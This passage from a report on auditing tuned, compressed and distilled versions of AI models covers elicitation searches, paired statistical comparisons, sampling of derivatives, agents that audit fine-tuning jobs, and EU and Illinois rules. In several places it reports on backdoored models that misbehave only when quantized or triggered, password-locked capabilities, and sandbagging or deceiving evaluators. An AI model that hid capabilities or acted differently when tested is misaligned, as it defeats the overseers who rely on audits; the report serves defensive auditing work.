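Some newer unlearning methods also seem to hold up fairly well after quantization. *KUDA* (2026) reports no consistent recovery at four or eight bits, even on the hazardous knowledge in WMDP, although the model lost some general ability at four bits. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) reports that its method keeps memorization low after four-bit quantization, but its results are mixed. The score for knowledge of the unlearned books fell by 5.4 points to 25.5, while the score for the unlearned news rose from 19.4 to 28.8. Each paper tests its own method, so an auditor should repeat the test on the model in question before relying on the claim.

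Quantization can also reveal problems unrelated to unlearning. *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues, 2026) shows that researchers can build models that behave well at full precision and badly once quantized. Auditing only the full-precision model can't rule this out, so the auditor also needs to test the quantized files that people will run.

### Does pruning have the same effect?

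Pruning affects small changes differently, because the weights it doesn't set to zero keep their exact values. Suppose a simple pruning rule zeroes every weight between −0.05 and 0.05. If unlearning moved a weight from 0.43 to 0.41, it stays at 0.41. If unlearning moved a weight from 0.03 to 0.01, pruning sets it to zero, as it would have if applied to the original model.

Pruning can erase the effects of unlearning only in the weights it removes, and it also removes whatever those weights contributed to the original knowledge. This suggests that pruning would usually restore less of that knowledge than four-bit quantization does, but this is a prediction from how the two methods work, not an experimental result. Che and colleagues included pruning among their tampering methods, and an auditor can easily do the same.

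If pruning makes a model worse at everything, its score on the suppressed subject may stay low even though the unlearning no longer works. An auditor who has the model from before unlearning should therefore prune it in the same way and test both pruned models on general questions as well as the suppressed subject. If the two score similarly on that subject, and the pruned model from before unlearning still scores well above guessing, pruning has probably undone the unlearning.

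### How many compressed versions should an auditor test?

An auditor can often test every common way of quantizing a model, because there are few choices. The main ones are precision, quantization method and calibration data. With two precisions and three calibration sets, GPTQ and AWQ would each give six versions. Simple rounding needs no calibration data, so it adds two, for a total of 14. None of these versions requires training, unlike the trials in a search over fine-tuning settings.

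At least one calibration set should cover the suppressed subject. Zhang and colleagues suggest that GPTQ and AWQ failed to preserve the unlearning partly because their calibration data was general text. The auditor should also test any quantized versions that the developer has published or that many people download, since these may leave some layers at higher precision.

Pruning adds the choice of how many weights to remove and which rule to use. Three amounts and two rules would give six pruned versions, and quantizing each in all 14 ways would give another 84. The auditor might test the 20 versions that use only one kind of compression, then a random sample of the 84 combinations. Fine-tuning the compressed models would make the search far larger, so it makes sense to start by fine-tuning the versions people are most likely to use and those that already show some recovery.

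## How should an audit compare tuned and untuned versions?

Tuned and untuned versions may do best in different configurations, so an auditor should run a separate search for each version, then test each in the best configuration found for it, using the same new questions for both.

### A paired design

The auditor tests both versions in the default configuration, then runs a separate search on each with the same search space, method, budget and questions. The auditor then tests each version's best configuration on the other version too. Two versions in three configurations give six scores on a shared held-out set.

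An audit must mark both versions' answers by the same rules, but it can use different prompts and settings for each. Government AI institutes make the same distinction in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026), noting that a model's poor results with an unsuitable prompt show little about what it could do with a suitable one.

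An equal budget can mean an equal number of trials or equal computing power. If a distilled model needs a tenth of the computing power its teacher needs to run, equal computing power would give it 400 trials for the teacher's 40. The larger search would probably find a higher score even if the two models were equally capable, so equal trials are better for comparing versions. Equal computing power is better for estimating what somebody with a fixed amount of money could achieve.

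Giving both versions the same number of trials can still be unfair if people have already spent months improving the default configuration for the untuned version. The auditor can reduce this advantage by starting both searches from every configuration known to work well, including the prompt and harness from the tuned version's training. If the search space includes fine-tuning, the auditor tries a configuration on the other version by repeating the training with the same data and settings, since copying the trained weights would only reproduce the first model.

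As a rule of thumb, the International Network suggests keeping two to five questions for informal exploration, 70 to 80 percent of the questions for the search and 20 to 30 percent for the final test. It adds that the number of questions matters more than these shares. On a benchmark of 500 questions, holding out a quarter would leave 125 for the final test, and the standard error of the difference between two versions would be about six percentage points. An auditor comparing versions will therefore often need a larger held-out set than this split provides.

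### An example with 400 questions

Suppose that the held-out set has 400 questions and the six scores are as follows. The figures are invented.

| Configuration | Untuned version | Tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 42% | 38% |
| Best found for the untuned version | 55% | 49% |
| Best found for the tuned version | 47% | 61% |

Tuning seems to lower the score by 4 points when both versions run in the default configuration, but to raise it by 6 when each runs in its own best configuration. The elicitation gap is 13 points for the untuned version and 23 for the tuned one. An auditor who had run both versions in only one of the searched configurations would have reported that tuning lowered the score by 6 points or raised it by 14, depending on the configuration.

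Trying each configuration on the other version also shows whether either search missed a better configuration. If the untuned version had scored 60 percent in the tuned version's configuration, its own search would have missed a better one, and the real difference between the versions might be only one percentage point. The auditor should check for this on the search questions, before using the held-out set, because choosing the higher of two held-out scores brings back some of the selection bias.

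The 6-point difference could also be luck. If the two scores were independent, the standard error of their difference would be

√(0.55 × 0.45 / 400 + 0.61 × 0.39 / 400) ≈ 0.035

or 3.5 points. The 95 percent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from −0.8 to 12.8 points, so the test is inconclusive. Tuning may have made no difference, or it may have added almost 13 points. The 4-point loss in the default configuration has nearly the same standard error and is also inconclusive.

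There is slightly better evidence that the tuned version gained more from the search. Its gain was 10 points larger, with a standard error of about 4.9 points if all four scores are independent. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.4 to 19.6 points, which just excludes zero.

### Comparing answers question by question

The calculation above ignores the fact that both versions answered the same questions. Some questions are hard for both versions and some are easy for both, and these say nothing about which version is better. Suppose the 400 questions divide like this:

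| | Tuned version right | Tuned version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned version right | 186 | 34 |
| Untuned version wrong | 58 | 122 |

The scores are still 55 and 61 percent, but the versions disagree on only 92 questions. For each question, the auditor records d, which is 1 if only the tuned version was right, −1 if only the untuned version was right and 0 otherwise. The average of d is 0.06, the same 6 points as before. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025) gives the paired standard error as the standard deviation of these differences divided by the square root of the number of questions:

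√(92/400 − 0.06²) / √400 ≈ 0.024

The standard error falls from 3.5 to 2.4 points, and the confidence interval becomes 1.3 to 10.7. The same scores now give fairly good evidence that the tuned version does better.

How much pairing helps depends on how often the versions agree. If they had disagreed on 160 questions, the interval would have run from −0.2 to 12.2, and the test would still have been inconclusive. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends pairing whenever practical, because even unrelated models tend to do poorly on the same questions. Two versions of one model will often agree more than unrelated models do, though running them in different configurations may reduce the agreement. The auditor should decide on the paired analysis in advance, because trying both calculations and reporting the more striking result would be another form of selection.

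Pairing also reduces the number of questions an audit needs. By the standard formula, detecting a true difference of 6 points in 80 percent of audits would take about 1,060 questions without pairing and about 490 with pairing, given the level of agreement in the example. *evalci* (2026) describes a software library that does this kind of calculation and can account for questions that are hard for both models.

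Asking each question several times reduces sampling noise, but five answers to each of 400 questions are not 2,000 independent results. The auditor can average the five answers to each question before comparing versions, or use *evalci*'s method, which resamples whole questions rather than single answers. The auditor also needs to correct for the number of tests when an audit covers many capabilities. Comparing two identical versions on 20 independent tests, each with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, gives a 64 percent chance of at least one false alarm.

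NIST, the US standards institute, proposes generalized linear mixed models for audits with many versions and tests. This method can estimate question difficulty and the AI models' ability together. Using data from 22 AI models on three benchmarks, NIST researchers report that it often measures uncertainty more precisely than current techniques.

None of these calculations accounts for luck in the search itself. A second search might have found a better or worse configuration, as it did for Park and colleagues on GAIA2. If luck in the search adds a standard deviation of 2 points to each version's best score, the standard error in the example rises to

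√(2.4² + 2² + 2²) ≈ 3.7 points

and the result is inconclusive again. The auditor can still say that the tuned version in its winning configuration beats the untuned version in its own. To claim that tuning raises what such a search can find, the auditor would have to repeat both searches and average the results.

### What does a null result support?

A null result can mean that the audit found no clear difference between the versions, or that it found no sign of a dangerous capability in either.

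Failing to find a difference doesn't show that the versions are equally capable. To support that claim, the auditor has to state beforehand how large a difference would matter, then show that the whole confidence interval lies within that limit. Suppose the limit is 5 points in either direction. With the paired standard error of 2.4 points, even a measured difference of zero would give an interval from −4.7 to 4.7, which barely fits. If the auditor only cares whether tuning made the model more dangerous, only the upper end has to be below 5.

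When a search finds no dangerous capability, the result applies only to the search space and budget the auditor used. As the coverage formula showed, after 40 failed random draws, about 7 percent of the space could still elicit the capability. A search over prompts provides little evidence about what fine-tuning could elicit. A developer who set out to deceive the auditor could use a cryptographic lock to defeat any feasible search.

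A curve of the best score against the budget shows whether the search had stopped making progress. To draw one, the auditor waits until the search is over and then scores the configuration that was leading at each stage on the held-out set. In the example, the curves might look like this:

| Trials | Untuned version | Tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Default only | 42% | 38% |
| 10 | 50% | 48% |
| 20 | 54% | 55% |
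| 40 | 55% | 61% |

The untuned version leads after 10 trials and the tuned version leads after 40, so the ranking depends on the number of trials. Over the last 20 trials, the tuned version gained six points and the untuned version gained only one. Another 40 trials might well raise the tuned version's score further, so its 61 percent is a poor estimate of the most it can do.

A flat curve is more reassuring, but it may only mean that the search method can't find better configurations. Scores can also jump when someone adds a new tool or kind of harness to the search space. An auditor should therefore allow a margin for later improvement, especially for open-weight models, which people can keep improving for years.

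Suppose a developer has decided to add safeguards if a model can score 70 percent on some test. The tuned version's score of 61 percent has a confidence interval of about 56 to 66 percent, which is below the limit. But if new techniques have added about 10 points to the scores of older models on similar tests, the tuned version could plausibly reach 76 percent without any change to its original training, so the auditor shouldn't report that it is safely below the limit.

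### How much elicitation is enough?

Developers and government testers agree that elicitation should reflect what a real attacker could do, but nobody has turned this into a generally accepted budget. Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind consider a conservative rule under which the tester puts in more effort than an attacker would, after adjusting for the quality of the work. They think this rule is probably too conservative and would take effort away from better ways to improve safety. They conclude that the right amount of effort is an open question.

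The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* focuses on the quality of the experiments and includes a checklist for researchers. They should choose a suitable baseline, decide on the type of analysis and run a pilot study. They should also fix glaring failures, check that the model uses its tools properly, try every prompting technique that could plausibly help, and report failed attempts so that colleagues don't repeat them. The institute points out that attackers differ in technical skill, subject knowledge and the computing power they can afford.

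An auditor can combine these two approaches by reporting a separate score for each type of attacker. The score for a beginner might come from a short search over prompts, and the score for a skilled group from a long search over harnesses. For an open-weight model, the score for a well-funded organization would also reflect fine-tuning. Separate scores are more informative than a single "maximum" because they show who could reach a given level of performance.

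Most auditors can't match the effort of a well-funded attacker, so they also need a margin. METR, an organization that tests whether AI models have dangerous autonomous abilities, lists a short research report on how to set a "safety margin" for improvements made to an agent after training. Shah and colleagues describe setting such a margin in either months or "effective compute", which is training compute adjusted for better methods. Developers then act when a model comes within the margin of a dangerous level, which gives them time to prepare safeguards.

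Open-weight models probably need a larger margin. In their *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) argue that evaluation results should trigger action at a lower capability level when a developer plans to publish the weights. After publication, the developer can't monitor how people use the model, take it back or force anyone to install a corrected version. The framework comes from Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organization, and Z.AI, which publishes open-weight models and would bear some of the burden of a stricter rule.

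A practical stopping rule is to keep doubling the search budget until a doubling raises the score by less than the smallest difference that would change the decision. In the example, if that difference were 5 points, the auditor could stop searching on the untuned version but not on the tuned one. The auditor would then give both versions the extra trials to keep the comparison fair.

### Which training stages and reasoning modes?

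Developers often save and publish several versions from the same training process. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) tested 12 versions of OLMo 3, an open model with 7 billion weights. One branch of its training produces Instruct, a general assistant, and another produces Think, a model that reasons at length. The table shows how often, on two benchmarks, a second language model judged the versions' answers to harmful requests to be unsafe.

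| Version of OLMo 3 | SORRY-Bench | AILuminate |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 39.0% | 35.4% |
| Instruct, after training on example answers | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| Instruct, final | 3.9% | 9.8% |
| Think, after training on example answers | 8.9% | 13.8% |
| Think, final | 7.6% | 15.3% |

The Instruct model was safest after training on example answers. In both branches, the unsafe rate on AILuminate rose during the next stage, which trains the model to prefer better answers over worse ones. By the end of training, the Instruct model's rate had doubled. An auditor who tested only the earlier version and assumed the final one was equally safe would have been wrong.

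The Think model gave more unsafe answers than the Instruct model, but the two were also trained with different data and objectives, so this comparison doesn't show that reasoning was the cause. Qwen3 allows a cleaner test because users can turn its reasoning mode on or off without changing the weights. At four sizes, turning it on raised the unsafe rate by 1.7 to 9.1 percentage points. The largest increase, from 31.7 to 40.8 percent, was in the model with 1.7 billion weights. Paired tests found significant differences at the three smaller sizes.

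Reasoning modes also make responses harder to score. A model can give harmful help in its reasoning and then refuse in its final answer, and users of an open-weight model can read both. Latif and colleagues therefore scored the reasoning and the final answer separately. They also tracked missing answers, because a model that runs out of tokens before it answers has not refused.

These benchmarks measure willingness rather than ability, but an auditor could use them to choose which versions to search for capabilities. A version that refuses less often may be the most convenient for an attacker to start from. For a company's own product, the essential versions are the one it will release and any earlier one that outsiders can obtain, each with reasoning on and off.

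### How can an auditor sample thousands of derivatives?

A popular open-weight model can have far more tuned versions than anyone could search. In *Safety Direction Adapter*, Han and Takahashi (2026) found about 2,700 models labeled as derivatives of four small base models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. They removed about half with a keyword filter, had a language model rate the documentation of the rest, and selected from the best-documented ones by hand. Their main study covered only 14 models, including the originals.

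They point out that this favors well-documented models, and the missing ones could easily be worse. Even so, the models they tested varied widely. Across eight versions of Llama-3.2-1B, safety scores averaged 4.9 points below those of the developer's Instruct model, and scores for refusing to help with cyberattacks averaged 4.8 points below. But one of the eight is the original base model, which had no instruction training. Without it, the average gaps are 3.1 and 0.6 points.

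The averages also hide the most worrying case. One fine-tuned model lost 14.2 points on safety and 29.9 on cyberattacks, while another gained 16.2 on cyberattacks. An auditor looking for dangerous derivatives should report the whole range and name the worst model, since someone who wants a harmful model can download that one.

Testing a random sample of derivatives lets an auditor draw conclusions about the untested ones. If 59 randomly chosen derivatives all pass, the auditor can conclude with 95 percent confidence that at most about 5 percent of the whole group would fail the same test. A sample chosen for good documentation can't support this conclusion, however large it is. But a random sample may leave out the few versions that most people use. A sensible plan is to test the most downloaded derivatives, add any whose training data covers the dangerous subject, and draw a random sample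 from the rest.

### When should an auditor test again?

New weights call for a new test, even if the change looks minor. So does a new harness or tool.

The configuration can also change without the auditor's knowledge. The International Network warns that companies hosting the same model may use different quantization or context lengths (the amount of text a model can take in), and that a host may change its settings later. Faulty software or a wrong prompt format can also make a model look weaker than it is. The Network suggests running a few questions first and comparing the results with published scores. In a paired audit, the auditor should also run both versions on the same hosting service where possible, because a difference between services could look like an effect of tuning.

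To avoid a wasteful full search after every change, the auditor could run each new version in the default configuration and in the best configurations from earlier searches, then search again if any score moves by more than an agreed amount. This may miss a version that needs a new configuration. In *CoTrace*, for example, the fine-tuned model looked much weaker than the original until the search found a harness that suited it. A fresh search at regular intervals, even when nothing seems to have changed, would catch some of these cases.

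### Agents that audit fine-tuning jobs

Some companies let customers fine-tune their models through an API, which can produce more versions than human auditors could examine. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) tested whether an AI agent could do some of the auditing. The agent, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4, could read the training data and question both the original and fine-tuned models. It then gave each fine-tuning job a risk score from 0 to 10.

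The test covered eight malicious fine-tuning jobs and five benign ones, and the agent audited each job 20 times with each set of tools. Every training example in the malicious jobs looked harmless on its own, so an ordinary content filter would have let the examples through. The table shows the share of audits of malicious jobs in which the agent caught the problem, at three false-alarm rates.

| Tools | 0% false alarms | 1% false alarms | 5% false alarms |
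|---|---|---|---|
| Questions to both models | 0% | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| Standard safety benchmark | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Training data | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Questions, data and a benchmark the agent could adapt | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| All tools | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |

Comparing the tuned and untuned models without seeing the training data was almost useless, because many of the malicious models behaved normally on a standard benchmark and became harmful only when a request matched a pattern from their training. After reading the data, the agent could work out the pattern and adapt the benchmark to it. An auditor with access to the training data should therefore read it before searching, since this can narrow the search to a small area that a general search would probably miss.

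The headline detection rate of 56.2 percent, achieved with all tools, depends on allowing a single false alarm. With five benign jobs and 20 audits of each, a false-alarm rate of 1 percent means one audit out of 100. If no false alarms are allowed, the detection rate falls to 6.2 percent. It hardly falls with the smaller set of tools in the fourth row, so that set may be the better choice for a company that can't tolerate false alarms. Some benign jobs received high scores partly because ordinary fine-tuning had weakened the model's safeguards.

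False alarms could also take up most of the reviewers' time. If one in 1,000 jobs is malicious, an agent with these rates that screened 10,000 jobs would catch about six of the ten malicious ones and wrongly flag about 100 others. That might still be manageable, since a person would review about 106 jobs instead of 10,000. But about four malicious jobs would get through, so a company would also need to watch how customers use the finished models.

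Egler and colleagues tested for harmful behavior, not new skills. An agent could also help with a capability audit by reading the training data and suggesting which subjects to test, but their results don't show how well that would work.

### What should the report record?

An auditor can't set up a paired comparison without knowing which model the tuned version came from. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examined the documentation of the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face. Almost all had a model card, a page describing the model, and 75.2 percent had fields about safety. But developers rarely disclosed in any standard way whether they had used distillation or another model's outputs in training, and more popular models were no better documented.

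Chae and colleagues propose a "safety card" that would list a model's ancestors, explain how the developer trained it to behave safely and report what testers observed. For a distilled model, the card should also state which weights the student started from. A card depends on the developer's honesty, so an auditor should treat it as a guide to what to test.

The audit report needs enough detail for someone else to repeat the comparison. The International Network recommends keeping full logs and a record of every setting the tester tried and rejected. The table adapts this advice to a comparison of two versions.

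| What to record | Why a reader needs it |
|---|---|
| Exact version, precision, hosting service and known ancestors of each model | Two models with the same name can behave differently |
| Default configuration and search space | The elicitation gap has no clear meaning without them |
| Every configuration tried, with its score and cost | Readers can see whether both versions had an equal chance |
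| How the auditor divided the questions | The final score is unbiased only if the search never used those questions |
| Whether safeguards were on or off | A refusal can look like a lack of ability |
| Marking rules, and checks of any automated judge against human judgments | An error in marking can favor one version |
| Results for each question, attempts per question and the paired standard error | Readers can redo the comparison |
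| Curve of best score against budget, and the margin for later improvement | Readers can judge how much weight a low score deserves |

The auditor should write down the search space, the budget and the smallest difference that matters before testing begins. Otherwise, the auditor may be tempted to keep searching on whichever version seems suspicious and stop early on the other. The International Network considers this kind of preregistration best practice, and *PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, proposes a protocol for it. If the plan changes during the audit, the report should explain why.

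If publishing the best-scoring configuration would help an attacker, the public report can give the scores and describe the search in general terms, while the developer and any responsible government body receive the full record.

### Balancing cost and coverage

A search of 40 trials on 200 questions requires 8,000 answers, so searching 20 tuned versions would require 160,000. The auditor could first screen all 20 in three configurations (the default, the best one for the untuned version and the one used in each tuned version's own training). This would take 12,000 answers on the same 200 questions. Full searches on the three highest scorers and two others chosen at random would add 40,000, for a total of 52,000, about a third of the answers needed to search all 20.

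The two random choices matter because screening can miss a version whose ability appears only in an unusual configuration. If a full search finds a large gain in either of them, the screening was unreliable and the auditor should search more of the remaining versions. If neither shows a gain, that is only weak evidence that the screening missed nothing. If exactly one of the 17 versions that didn't stand out has a hidden capability, two random choices have only a 12 percent chance of including it.

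Getting a model's answer to a multiple-choice question may cost a fraction of a cent, while an agent can work on one task for hours. When tasks are expensive, an auditor may have to choose between a broad search on one version and a narrow search on several. The broad search is usually better before a developer publishes a model's weights, since the developer can't take them back afterward. For a hosted model that changes every few weeks, frequent narrow searches are more likely to catch a problem while the company can still withdraw the version.

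## What do laws and developers' own policies require?

The European Union's AI Act requires companies that offer the most advanced general-purpose AI models in the EU to assess them for systemic risks, such as help with making biological weapons or carrying out large cyberattacks. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic calculations that computers perform. Companies can show that they meet these duties by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission describes as voluntary. The rules on elicitation are in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which independent experts drafted assuming it would apply to only about five to 15 companies. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, considers this chapter the clearest statement so far of how the EU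 expects developers to test their most advanced models.

### How much elicitation does the Code require?

Developers that sign the Code must use elicitation techniques that are at least state of the art, which the chapter defines as going beyond accepted best practice. The techniques must minimize the risk that testers underestimate the model's capabilities and that the model deceives them, for example by sandbagging. The chapter's examples include extra computing power at test time, better harnesses and tools, prompt engineering and fine-tuning.

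A developer's elicitation must at least match the abilities of people who might realistically misuse the model and the way the developer expects people to use it, including their harness and tools. For an open-weight model, the first requirement should mean searching over fine-tuning settings. If people can reach the model only through an API without fine-tuning, searching over prompts and harnesses might be enough, unless the developer thinks somebody could steal the weights.

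The chapter doesn't specify how skilled or well funded these people are, or how many configurations a developer should try. It does define an attacker for a different purpose, protecting the weights from theft. That attacker is comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. If a group like this spent a tenth of its budget on elicitation, at an assumed €3 per GPU-hour, it could buy about 33,000 GPU-hours. A 299-trial search on a model with 70 billion weights is roughly estimated to take 1,400, less than a twentieth of that, so a 40-trial search would be modest by this standard.

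The Code also requires scientific rigor. Its examples of how developers can demonstrate this include using enough questions, keeping test data out of training, repeating tests under different conditions and reading transcripts. Because these are only examples, a developer could leave some of them out. A developer could also keep the test questions out of training but still use them to choose the best of 40 prompts, which would inflate the score. For a dangerous capability, this is the safer kind of error because it makes the model look more capable.

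When developers decide whether a risk is acceptable, they must add a safety margin that allows for under-elicitation and improvements after the test. The chapter does not specify how large this margin must be.

### When must outsiders test the model?

Both independent evaluators and the developer's own staff must test the model. The developer has to give both groups enough access, time and computing power. Depending on the test, access can include the model's activations and the version with the fewest safeguards. The chapter doesn't list permission to fine-tune the model, so evaluators should ask for it explicitly. In the experiments on password-locked models, fine-tuning was often the most reliable way to bring out a hidden capability.

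According to the chapter, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most risks and evaluation methods. For a team of three working eight hours a day, that is 480 person-hours. The blue team in the UK AI Security Institute's auditing game had half as much time for five models and judged only two of them correctly. However, the 20 days must also cover designing the tests, fixing software problems and analyzing the results.

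A developer can go without independent evaluators if it can't find qualified ones. It must have started looking early, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days, and must account for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. This exception could matter while there are few qualified evaluators.

After release, the developer must give some independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. It can't retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and it normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

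### What counts as a "similarly safe" model?

Developers can skip the independent evaluation before release, and the free access afterward, if a model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must have passed a full assessment or have been on the market before the Code was published. The developer must not foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause harm. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on "light-weight" benchmarks, within a negligible margin of error. The developer can disregard small increases that don't materially raise the risk.

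This exemption matters for tuned versions because a developer might use the untuned version as the reference. In the invented example in the last section, the tuned version scored 4 points lower in the default configuration but 6 points higher after a search. Comparing default scores could exempt the more capable model. The chapter appears to guard against this, because developers must run these benchmarks under the same rules as other evaluations, including those on elicitation. But separate searches on both models would not be light-weight, and it is unclear how much elicitation the Commission will expect.

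The benchmark rule is also hard to apply statistically. If two models are equally capable, each has about an even chance of scoring higher on any one benchmark. On ten independent benchmarks, the chance that the new model never scores higher is 1 in 1,024, so developers will depend heavily on the permitted margin of error. They could make the decision less arbitrary by using a paired design and setting the largest acceptable increase in advance.

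### Who is responsible for a modified model?

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat everything the original developer does to a model after its main training run as part of the same model. If the developer fine-tunes or quantizes the model, the developer's existing duties cover the new version. Another company that modifies the model becomes a provider with its own duties only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. An indicator of such a change is that the modification used more than one third of the compute that trained the original.

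If a modifier does not know how much compute was used to train the original model and cannot estimate it, the threshold for a model with systemic risk is one third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

Few modifications come close to these thresholds. For many large language models, the guidelines estimate training compute as

compute ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. A model with 400 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens would need about 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. To reach a third of that, another company would have to train all the weights on five trillion more tokens. Fine-tuning on ten million tokens would use about one 500,000th of the threshold.

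Che and colleagues showed with single-step fine-tuning runs that a much smaller change can still have a large effect on what the model will do. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently meet its criterion, and says it may change its approach. Since compute is only an indicator, the Commission might also be able to treat a dangerous modification as significant even if it used little compute, though a company that used so little would have little reason to expect this.

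Quantization and pruning fall even further below the threshold, because neither needs any training.

Distillation is harder to classify, since a student with random starting weights may count as a new model instead of a modified one. Training a student with 8 billion weights on one trillion tokens would use about 4.8 × 10^22 FLOP, which is below the guidelines' 10^23 level for identifying general-purpose models and far below the threshold for systemic risk. The compute used to train the teacher doesn't count. Generating private training data with the teacher counts toward the systemic-risk threshold, but for a teacher with 400 billion weights this would add only about 8 × 10^23 FLOP. The Commission can designate a general-purpose model below the compute threshold as posing systemic risk, but someone would first have to notice the model's capabilities.

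The table applies these rules to versions of a model that already poses systemic risk. The entries on distillation are an interpretation, because the guidelines don't settle that case.

| Change | Made by the original developer | Made by another company |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning with little compute | Existing duties apply | Usually no duties as a provider |
| Further training with over a third of the original compute | Existing duties apply | Becomes a provider, with systemic-risk duties |
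| Quantization or pruning | Existing duties apply | Usually no duties as a provider |
| Distillation into a small student | Existing duties probably apply | Probably judged as a new model by its own compute and capabilities |

The guidelines justify the threshold partly on the grounds that the original developer can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the risk. This implies that the developer should foresee the effects of smaller ones. The Code supports this reading because it requires safeguards that are robust enough against fine-tuning attacks, given how the developer plans to release the model. For an open-weight model, the original developer's search over fine-tuning settings may therefore be the only legally required test that covers most of the versions people later make.

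### What can the Commission enforce?

The Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to demand information, evaluate models itself, order a developer to reduce risks or recall a model, and impose fines. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have until August 2, 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

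For companies that signed the Code, the Commission plans to focus on whether they follow it. Other companies must show in some other way that they comply, and may face more requests for information and access. The Commission also intends to take into account that outside evaluation is a young field whose methods may be inconsistent at first. An early enforcement case over a weak search would therefore probably need clear evidence that the developer ignored well-known techniques.

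Developers also have to complete the assessment behind their risk report, and update the report, before they release a deliberate change that materially undermines their earlier conclusions. Such changes can include further training, new tools and more computing power at inference. Developers may also have to update the report when evaluation methods improve, even if the model stays the same. A new harness that greatly raises scores on similar models could therefore make an old assessment out of date.

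### Illinois audits the developer's promises

In July 2026, Illinois became the first US state to require annual independent audits of large developers of frontier models, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues report in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The law, SB 315, takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the audit requirement doesn't begin until January 1, 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. It applies to developers whose annual revenue, including that of their affiliates, is above $500 million.

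These audits differ from the capability audits described so far because the auditors must determine whether developers are following their own published safety protocols, as the law firm Akerman explains. If a developer has promised to fine-tune each new model in 40 different ways, an auditor can check that it did, but a promise of only "appropriate" elicitation leaves the auditor much less to check. A developer could therefore pass the audit after a weak search, as long as its protocol didn't promise a better one.

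The law requires each developer's safety framework to explain how the developer uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and how well its safeguards work. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), the law also sets rules for auditors' access and for reporting, keeping and publishing audit results.

The Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315* requires developers to publish a transparency report before or when they deploy a new or "substantially modified" frontier model. Developers have much of the say over which modifications count as substantial, though a large developer's framework must explain how it decides when a modification requires disclosure. An auditor can check whether the developer applied its own rule, but the rule might exclude quantized versions or short fine-tuning runs.

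Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* adds that compute used for material modifications to an earlier model counts toward the law's threshold of 10^26 operations. This makes it harder to avoid the law by dividing training into stages. A small company that fine-tunes someone else's model would still be exempt from the annual audit because of the revenue threshold.

### What do developers disclose?

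The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares the disclosures of eight developers with the Code's rules on elicitation. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic reported using flexible token limits in cybersecurity tests and gave "pass@5" results for some tests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Pass@5 is the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds. If each attempt independently has a 20 percent chance of success, pass@5 is about 67 percent (1 − 0.8^5).

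Both practices make it less likely that a test will understate the model's ability. But a reader also needs to know how many prompts and harnesses the developer tried, whether it searched over fine-tuning settings, and whether scores were still rising when it stopped. Without these details, a list of techniques could describe an afternoon's work or months of searching. The comparison covers models from 2025, so it is weak evidence about what developers do now.

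OpenAI gave a fuller account of its elicitation in the gpt-oss study, which used a version of the model that almost never refused requests. Google DeepMind also favors testing without safeguards in its safety strategy. The Code similarly defines a model to include its most advanced versions, the corresponding versions with few or no safeguards, and the versions that many people use.

The Code requires developers to run lighter tests on early checkpoints (versions saved during training) at chosen points in development, but these don't have to meet the full elicitation standard. The complete assessment comes before release, and the developer can reuse earlier results that are still appropriate. Reusing results saves work, but they can be misleading if later training makes the model less safe, as it did with OLMo 3's Instruct model.

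### Why do developers limit their searches?

Limited resources are one reason to stop well before trying every configuration. Shah and colleagues worry that too much elicitation would crowd out other safety work. Trying dozens of settings may also be unrealistic if each one requires a training run as long as those for gpt-oss.

An outside evaluator with access to a model's weights or internal values could leak them. Under the Code, developers should consider this security risk when deciding how much access to give. Publishing the most effective harness or fine-tuning settings could also help attackers directly.

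These are good reasons to limit a search or keep the winning configuration secret, but a developer can still disclose how large the search was. The Code already requires developers to tell the EU's AI Office how they elicited the model, how it scored across versions, and how the risk with safeguards compares with the risk when the model is fully elicited. They must also provide at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation.

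The public may see much less. Developers have to publish only a summary, and only where one is necessary to assess or reduce the risk, and they can remove sensitive details. They could still publish the number of configurations tested, the total compute and a curve of the best score against the search budget. These details would give an attacker little help but would let outside researchers judge whether a low score came from a serious search.
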